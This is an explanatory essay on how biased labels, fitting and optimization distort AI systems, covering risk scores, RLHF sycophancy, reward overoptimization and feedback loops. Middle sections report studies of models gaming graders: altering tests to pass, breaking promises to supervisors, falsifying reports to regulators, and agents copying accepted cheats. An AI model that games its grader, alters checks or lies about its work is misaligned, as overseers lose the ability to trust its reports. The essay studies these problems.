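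Unlike a biased score, however, this AI is hostile. To reach −0.6, it has to identify who needs treatment and report close to the opposite. Biased records usually do less harm. If the hospital's records missed most of the successes in the smaller group, and showed the treatment working for four in ten of its members, the hospital would treat nobody and get 0, as it did before it had the attribute. *Friend or Foe* leaves partly aligned systems to future work in its conclusion. For a score trained on a biased label, −0.6 is therefore the worst possible result in this example and is a poor guide to the likely result.

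### More examples from the disadvantaged group

A common response to unfair predictions is to collect more data about the people whom a model serves badly. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how much this helps when some of the labels are wrong. They used seven datasets, two of them made up of medical images, and compared groups in eight ways. In the training data, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, and then tested the models on the original labels. (A diagnosis counts as favorable here because it leads to care.)

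The table shows the gap between the two groups in the true-positive rate, which is the share of people with a favorable true label whom the model also labels favorably. The last column shows how well the other inputs reveal a person's group, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for certainty.

| What the model predicts, and groups compared | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed | Group revealed by inputs |
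|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| High income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Chest disease, by gender | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Low violent crime, by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Good credit, by age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| No reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
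| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Changing a fifth of the favorable labels significantly widened the gap in four of the eight comparisons, and more than doubled it for income by gender. The effect was strongest where the inputs revealed the group, as we would expect from the formula in the admissions study. A model that can tell the groups apart can lower its predictions for just one of them. Otherwise, it will lower them for similar people in both groups, as happened with the employment data. This keeps the gap small but also harms some people in the other group.

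Missing data mattered much less. When the labels were accurate, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group's examples hardly changed the gap in most comparisons. When a fifth of the favorable labels were changed, the gap in six of the eight comparisons was smaller with the group left out of the training data altogether than with it included. A model trained without the group applies what it has learned from the other group's accurate labels. A model also trained on the mislabeled examples learns to predict worse outcomes for people in the disadvantaged group than for others with similar records, and more of these examples strengthen that pattern.

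The evidence that inclusion hurts is fairly weak. Most of the six differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, and only the one for income by marital status stood out. Leaving a group out also works only if the inputs relate to the outcome in much the same way for both groups. The experiments better support a more modest conclusion, that including people whose labels are biased may not help them.

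### Outputs more skewed than the labels

Fitting a biased label can do more than copy its error. A model's outputs are sometimes more skewed than the labels it was trained on, which researchers call bias amplification. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

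Glickman and Sharot suspected that noise in the answers was responsible, so they trained the network on two other sets of labels, each with the same 3-point tilt toward "sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network's tilt was also 3 points. When the labels were otherwise random, the network called every group of faces sad.

In the second result, the amplification came from turning a probability into a yes-or-no answer, which is a form of cutoff. If labels are random except that 53% of them say "sad", the best prediction for any picture is a 53% chance of "sad", which is exactly as skewed as the labels. But the network had to choose one answer, and "sad" was always more likely to match the label. A hospital that predicts a patient's bill in dollars doesn't apply a cutoff until it decides which patients to enroll.

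Amplification also depends on how the model learns. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) trained image classifiers on pictures from two artificial groups, normal and color-inverted. The labels were accurate, and "bias" meant the correlation between group and correct answer, which the researchers controlled. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the thing pictured. It was strongest early in training, when the classifier relied on the group, and faded as accuracy improved, apart from a slight rise near the end. When the group was the harder of the two to recognize, the early outputs were less skewed than the labels. Very small and very large models amplified more than those in between.

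In these experiments, a closer fit mostly reduced the problem. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about small groups. Training first finds a model that suits the majority and only later adjusts it for the minority. In one test, where the minority made up about 3% of the images, the adjustment took another 469 passes through the data. Stopping early would have produced a model that looked accurate overall but had learned almost nothing specific to the minority.

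In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) find that bias amplification can rise with training time and then level off in simplified models with more parameters than examples. However, they measure amplification by comparing the gap in error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under a separate model for each group. Their result therefore concerns which group gets less accurate predictions, not whether the predictions lean in one direction.

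### When a biased label still helps

This doesn't mean that a better prediction of a flawed label is generally bad. In an appendix to a 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the true outcome only by noise unrelated to the inputs, adding inputs never worsens predictions of the true outcome. Many labels are both noisy and biased, and for these, the information in the added inputs may improve predictions of the true outcome more than the bias worsens them.

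The best practical evidence of this comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Foster placement is probably a biased proxy for danger, because it reflects the agency's own past decisions.

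Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Teams with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable rise in harm to them. The result for Black children is less certain because they made up only about 4% of the sample.

The social workers made the final decision, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Grimon and Mills found signs in the teams' notes that the score had turned the teams' attention to other information, such as changes in a family's circumstances, and they estimate that following the score automatically would have worked less well. Because the trial compared having a score with not having one, it shows that a score trained on a biased label can protect the children it concerns, but it did not test whether a closer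 fit to foster placements would have protected more of them.

Information about group membership can also help when an input is flawed but the label is sound. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a risk score for colorectal cancer. The score used family history of the disease, and the quality of that information varied by race. Adding race improved the score's predictions and increased the share of Black people in the high-risk group. A model given a patient's race could use it to correct for poor records, whereas the model in the admissions study that could detect gender used it to reproduce the bias in the labels. A developer therefore needs to know whether the error is in the inputs or the label before deciding whether to fit the label more closely.

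### Where the harm stops

The harm from fitting can grow, then, but it has a limit. With squared error, the best prediction $f^*(x)$ is the average label for each kind of case, and its error as a measure of the true goal has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f^*(x)-G)^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[m-G \mid x])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid x)]$$

The first part is the bias taken from the label $m$, and the second is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the inputs are known. Neither depends on how long the model trains. Once the model has learned the average label for each kind of case, more training adds no harm of this kind.

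New inputs divide people into finer kinds of case, which can only raise the bias and lower the uncertainty, or leave them unchanged. An input helps if it lowers the uncertainty more than it raises the bias. In the policing model, adding the neighborhood lowers the uncertainty from 0.974 to 0.970 but raises the bias from 0.004 to 0.171. No set of inputs can raise the bias above $\mathbb{E}[(m-G)^2]$, the average squared error of the labels. Only a model that hasn't finished learning, or has overfitted, can do worse than this.

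The limit applies to predictions, and decisions based on them can still be extreme. In the admissions study, the bias in the predictions never exceeded the 5 points built into the labels. But most applicants' true scores lay between 10 and 17, so 5 points was a very large handicap. When the researchers simulated admitting the top fifth by predicted score, almost no women got in.

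## What does active search add to a biased proxy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, applies both fitting and search to the same flawed labels. Developers first fit a reward model to human raters' choices between pairs of answers. The reward model picks up the raters' biases, much as the health-cost score picked up unequal spending. The developers then optimize the chatbot's policy against the reward model. Because the labels stay the same, comparing the reward model with the finished chatbot shows what optimization does to the bias.

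### From the raters to the reward

Feedback training can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this should happen.

They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, so that an answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. The reward model can learn to favor agreement only from mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each sort. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, the probability that raters prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

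$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_0))}}$$

The difference in reward between two answers is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging these log-odds over mixed pairs, with $y_1$ as the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices fit the model and data is unlimited, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive.

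The bias can be negative even when agreement wins most of the comparisons. Suppose nine in ten corrections are ordinary, and raters prefer agreement to them 60% of the time. The rest are excellent, and raters prefer agreement to them only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all mixed comparisons, but the reward model favors correction because the few lopsided losses pull the average log-odds down to about −0.09.

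Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

### From the reward to the chatbot

Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_0$. If $\lambda$ is the weight on that penalty, the best policy is

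$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Two invented cases show what this does to a chatbot that initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. In the "slight bias" case, every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, which corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer in 62% of pairs that contain one of each. In the "rare flattery" case, corrections have a reward of 1 and ordinary agreement has a reward of 0, but the 1% of the base chatbot's answers that agree in an especially charming way have a reward of 2.

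| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Agreement, slight bias | Agreement, rare flattery |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 99.6% |

The reward model reproduces the raters' slight bias, a 62% preference, without amplifying it, as a well-fitted predictor should. The policy optimized against it ends up agreeing 97% of the time, although neither the labels nor the reward model has changed.

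The rare-flattery case is harder to monitor during training. Agreement has a lower average reward than correction, so mild optimization makes the chatbot more honest. Stronger optimization then finds the charming answers and reverses the improvement. A developer who checked at $\lambda = 0.5$ would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues' general result covers both cases. For any behavior $g$, the change in its average under optimization is

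$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\lambda}\big).$$

Optimization makes a behavior more common if, among the base policy's own answers, the behavior tends to occur in those with a high exponential weight. When optimization is weak, the change in the behavior's frequency is close to $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)/\lambda$, so only average rewards matter. As optimization gets stronger, the highest-scoring answers largely determine the change, for much the same reason that the tail of the error matters under a strict cutoff.

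The change also depends on how often the base policy already shows the behavior. Shapira and colleagues point out that a chatbot confident of the facts almost never agrees with the false belief, so it has little sycophancy to amplify. But strong optimization can still raise the rate substantially. With the slight bias, a chatbot that starts out agreeing once in a thousand times would agree about 13% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$.

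The formula resembles the hospital's cutoff in that it only reweights answers the base policy could already give. But a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the formula has vastly more candidates to work with than a list of patients provides. A cutoff also limits how much more common a type of patient can become, while the formula sets no such limit for a type of answer.

### Tests on public reward models

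Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

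They then let a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. They had measured what the reward favored on answers from a different model, so the pattern was not just a quirk of the answers being chosen from. The chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

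These experiments start from finished reward models, so they are better evidence for the account of how a reward changes behavior than for that of how raters' biases get into the reward. For the latter, Shapira and colleagues rely on their theorems and on Sharma and colleagues' earlier finding that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

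### Gold and proxy reward models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of how optimization makes a reward model less reliable, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Having people judge answers at every stage of training was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the true goal. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labeled by this "gold" model. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

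The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, which is what researchers mean by overoptimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the proxy helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that benefit declines.

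The curve for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. So by distance alone, search appears able to go proportionally further past its peak than selection before losing all its gains.

The effort needed to cover the distance reverses this impression. If best-of-$n$ peaks at 100 answers, doubling the distance means quadrupling the KL divergence, which takes about 5 million answers. Under reinforcement learning without a penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would wipe out the whole gain. These figures extrapolate the fitted curves beyond the range that was tested, but they suggest why overoptimization is mostly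 a concern in training. A developer is unlikely to generate 5 million answers to one question by accident, but could easily let a training run go on too long.

Search did better by one measure. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-$n$, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold model both labeled the data and judged the outcome, so the labels had no built-in bias against the goal. The proxies were wrong because they were small or trained on too few comparisons, and larger proxies trained on more data held up better. Shapira and colleagues instead assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and biased raters. A developer whose chatbot gets worse under optimization needs to know which situation applies, because more comparisons should help if the reward model is merely inaccurate, but if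 the raters are biased, more comparisons of the same kind only make the reward model reproduce their bias more exactly.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when more capable agents optimize a flawed reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic response, blood-sugar control for people with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the wrong weight to part of the goal, and others replaced it with a related quantity. The researchers made the agents more capable by enlarging their networks, training them longer, letting them act more precisely or giving them clearer observations.

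In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline came with a sudden change in behavior.

One of the sudden changes happened in a task where cars merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. An agent with a small network merged its car into the traffic, but an agent with a network above a certain size stopped its car on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway. The stopped car's commute, however, went on indefinitely. Nothing in the smaller agents' results suggested that a slightly larger one would do this.

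Nothing quite like that stopped car happens with a risk score. Closer fitting and stricter cutoffs work on patterns already in the records, while stopping on the ramp was a new action that was worth taking only because of the proxy.

Tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, which reused three of these simulators, and puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues also support the finding that agents exploit flawed rewards. But greater capability does not always make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model started out better than a smaller one, gained less from the reward model, and did not overoptimize more. A larger policy is dangerous when its size lets it do something the proxy overrates, which may not be the case for a model that writes short answers.

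### Tactics aimed at the grader

In 2022, Gao and colleagues left out one form of Goodhart's law, in which the policy deliberately manipulates its proxy, because they thought their models were too weak to do this. Newer models write unprompted about their graders, the automated processes that score their outputs. But what they write is weak evidence of why they act. Their ordinary behavior doesn't settle the question either, because a model that tries to score well with its grader and a model that tries to help its users act alike as long as the grader rewards helpful work.

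Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers about what different parties want. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

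The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. They set two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one party, the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tasks and uncertain on the other two.

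The researchers also tested a higher-stakes choice than punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed it to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents had described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% if they had described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

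The 87% was close to the rate at which the late version had broken its promise before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The 9% is striking because it shows that the late version could keep its promise, and mostly did when it had learned that its grader wanted honesty. The worry is that such a model may lie when it thinks no grader cares about honesty.

Training that directly rewards cheating had a similar effect. An outside group had trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, that learned to pass coding tests by altering the tests. On one point of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader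 than a single trick.

The o3 result comes from one training run. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made a first attempt to repeat it on another model. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may mean that Olmo's training differed in some important way, or that the method did not work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, it is reasonable to believe that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward, but not that it usually does.

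The health-cost score could not have learned such a tactic, because its loss depended only on how far its predictions were from the recorded bills. An auditor who used a new measure could therefore trust that the score would behave as usual, whereas a reward-seeking agent may behave differently once it recognizes an audit.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training on a wide variety of tasks might prevent this, because a trick that fools one grader should fail with others. Recent theory suggests that variety has another effect.

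The theory uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a simple policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and the reward depended on the quality of the action. A separate trait had no effect on the reward, but it still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when it was negatively correlated. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy has the same structure, with the exponential weight in place of reproductive success.

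Redwood Research argues, without equations, that training reinforces whatever ways of thinking lead to the reinforced behavior, and that the result also depends on how likely each way of thinking was at the start.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, formalizes such arguments in a framework that measures the pressures making a trait more or less common in training. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

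Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model begins with two habits that earn equal reward. One is a trick that works only in a particular environment and starts with a weight of one in ten. The other is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which works in every environment but starts with a weight of one in a million. Each successful use doubles a habit's weight, and there is enough compute for 20 rounds.

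- If all 20 rounds take place in one environment, both habits double 20 times. The trick remains 100,000 times as common.
- If the rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each local trick doubles only twice, and its weight reaches 0.4. The general habit still doubles 20 times, and its weight reaches about 1.05.

Variety in training doesn't change how fast the general habit grows, but it removes most of the practice that competing habits would get. In the more careful toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability of reward-seeking.

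This reasoning assumes that success in one environment strengthens the general habit in all others. It also compares reward-seeking only with local tricks. Honestly trying to do what the user wants is a general habit too, and varied training should strengthen it for the same reason, wherever graders reward honest work. Variety probably favors reward-seeking most when many of the graders are faulty in different ways, because honest effort then often goes unrewarded, while attention to the grader keeps earning reward.

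### Habits that carry over

An agent that learns to cheat on one task may cheat on others, and other agents may copy it. By contrast, a bias in the health-cost score stays in that score and doesn't affect how another model reads X-rays or how the same hospital schedules operations.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions told them not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

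Agents in teams could read a file showing their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents may have treated the mark as permission. In support of this, Vaid found that cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the code stayed the same but an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

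Many agents also cheated when nothing in the record permitted it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents code that would pass.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

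Vaid's results show that a team of agents can search together even when none of them is learning in the usual sense. Some agents try things, the test marks what passes, and others reuse it, so one agent's discovery reaches agents that would probably never have made it alone. Vaid never trained the models, so the results do not show what optimization does to a policy. Vaid also leaves open whether accepted cheats would cause lasting harm if they ended up in later models' training data.

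Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic on habits that come from training. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The model cheated inventively on other graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the ordinary version on requests unrelated to grading, such as a user asking for help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests too by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

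The habit therefore carried over to anything that looked like a graded task, which fits what Højmark and colleagues found in o3. This makes it hard to judge the extent of the damage from the subject of the training tasks. A developer would want to know which situations the model treats as graded, and these may differ from the ones the developer would consider graded.

### When harder optimization did no harm

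Pushing harder on an imperfect proxy is sometimes safe or even useful. With four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards, the true reward did not fall as agents improved. Where public reward models favored correcting the user, choosing from more answers made chatbots less sycophantic. Errors in a reward do no damage if they don't favor anything bad that the policy can do.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a compatible result in an economic model that also treats feedback training as exponential reweighting. Training improves welfare when the objective is stable and the reward matches it, but can amplify the error when the learned reward departs from true quality. Gans adds that even with a good reward, an AI model concentrated on one set of priorities becomes less useful to people with different ones.

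Good habits can carry over too. OpenAI researchers added a small share of conversations that rewarded truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction to ordinary reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking. The gains held up fairly well against hostile prompts and later training on harmful examples.

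But benchmarks are graded tasks, so a model that had only learned what graders like would also do well on many of them. The model's resistance to hostile prompts is some evidence against that explanation. A stronger test would be to give this model the invented documents Højmark and colleagues used and see whether it stays honest after learning that its grader prefers something else.

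## Do risk scores change the world they measure?

The argument that a risk score doesn't search depends on its predictions not affecting the data. They don't affect it in one round of training, because last year's patients have already incurred their bills. But developers refit scores on new records, which come from people whom an earlier version of the score has affected. When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges a high interest rate, the payments make default more likely, and developers train the next version of the score on the result.

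The bank example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. This influence can also make a prediction wrong. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers go there and the road fills up.

### Learning and steering

Let $D(f)$ be the data that result once people act on a predictor $f$. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things a developer might aim for. A predictor $f_S$ is performatively stable if no other predictor would fit the data it produces any better:

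$$f_S \in \arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim D(f_S)}\big[\ell(f(x),m)\big]$$

A predictor $f_O$ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

$$f_O \in \arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim D(f)}\big[\ell(f(x),m)\big]$$

In the formula for stability, the data stay the same while the candidates vary. In the formula for optimality, $f$ appears under the expectation sign, as the boat's policy did in its training problem, so a predictor can reduce its error by making people easier to predict.

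A version of the paper's coin-flip example, with invented numbers, shows the difference. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it treated everyone alike, 62% of one group and 38% of the other would default. For every point by which a prediction differs from 50%, the actual default rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction, because of the interest rate the bank charges. Compare two scores the bank could use:

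| | Stable score | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rates | 66% and 34% | 74% and 26% |
| Actual default rates once the bank acts | 66% and 34% | 68% and 32% |
| Squared error on the data it produces | 0.2244 | 0.2212 |
| Squared error on the stable score's data | 0.2244 | 0.2308 |

The stable score predicts both groups' default rates exactly. The optimal score misses each rate by six percentage points, but its prediction error is lower because it pushes the groups' default rates further apart, and individual outcomes are less uncertain at a default rate of 68% than at 66%. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's prediction error. Borrowers in the riskier group are worse off under either score than if the bank had treated everyone alike, and they fare worst under the optimal score.

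Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two routes to low error "learning" and "steering". Learning means fitting current conditions well, and steering means moving people to conditions that are easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining fits each new score to the defaults that followed the last one, without accounting for how the new score will change them. Suppose the bank's first score predicts the original 62% for the riskier group. Defaults rise to 65%, so the second score predicts 65%, defaults rise to 65.75%, and the process settles at 66%. If the bank began with the optimal score, which predicts 74%, it would see 68% of the group default, lower its prediction to 68%, and drift back to 66%. Retraining would therefore move the bank away from a score chosen for its effect on borrowers. To find the optimal score, the bank would have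 to know how borrowers respond to scores it has never used, or try those scores out on them. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be rewritten as reinforcement learning.

Stability is weak evidence that a score is good, though. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable score produces never give a reason to change it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable score can be far from optimal even by its own measure of error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which the predictions match the outcomes exactly but explain none of the variation between people.

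### Patrols that follow the records

Predictive policing shows how retraining can enlarge an error without anyone steering it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two districts. In the model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes in.

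Suppose first that crime is equally common in both districts. Half the patrols should go to each, but the urn does not tend toward an even split. Its long-run share of red balls is random, and the distribution of that share depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379, the numbers of recorded incidents in the two Oakland districts the researchers used, the split will almost certainly stay within about three percentage points of 62% to 38%. The officer finds more crime in A because the officer is there more often, so the new records repeat the original imbalance.

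If the crime rates in two areas differ at all, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. For example, if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, B should get only 52% of patrols but eventually gets all of them.

That result can take a very long time to appear. If the two districts start level, B gets 90% of the patrols only after its records have grown about 30 billion-fold. Real software converges sooner because it discards old data. When Ensign and colleagues removed 1% of the balls each day and used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, the simulated patrols converged on the district with more crime within 1,000 days, although its crime rate justified only 57% of them.

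Reports from residents also matter, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrols count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%, a modest error. But when the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes.

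They correct for this by discarding records in proportion to the patrols. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Crimes in A then enter the data at a rate proportional to $0.9 \times 0.1$, and crimes in B at a rate proportional to $0.1 \times 0.9$, so only the difference in crime remains. In simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right split. The correction assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice and record a given crime in either district. If officers make arrests in A for things they overlook in B, the label is biased, and the correction does not remove that bias.

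Economists had already used the urn to model how people learn in games, with each ball standing for a past reward. Predicting, patrolling and retraining together therefore amount to a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is a discovered crime, even though nobody wrote down a reward and the software only fits its records. The system has just two actions, both of which the police already took, so it does not behave like the boat.

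### Predictions that come true and predictions that backfire

Decisions based on a score can also hide its faults or expose them. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) compares two cases. In one, based on a system in Austria, an employment service predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and caseworkers use the predictions to assign people to training programs. Some policymakers want to reserve the best programs for people at moderate risk because they believe training is wasted on those at high risk. Under that policy, people at high risk miss out on training and stay unemployed, as predicted.

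Their earlier analysis of Swiss records suggests the belief is wrong. High-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programs but stood to gain the most from them. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's prospects of finding work without increasing overall long-term unemployment.

The other case is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had always treated them intensively. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, they would send these patients home and more of them would die, which would make the prediction of low risk wrong.

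The pneumonia error would cause deaths, but people would notice it because the deaths would contradict the predictions. The unemployment score would keep looking accurate. Zezulka and Genin consider that kind of error more insidious, since officials may take the accuracy as proof that nothing could have turned out differently. Testing on new data, the standard check on a risk score, is least useful when the score has helped produce that data.

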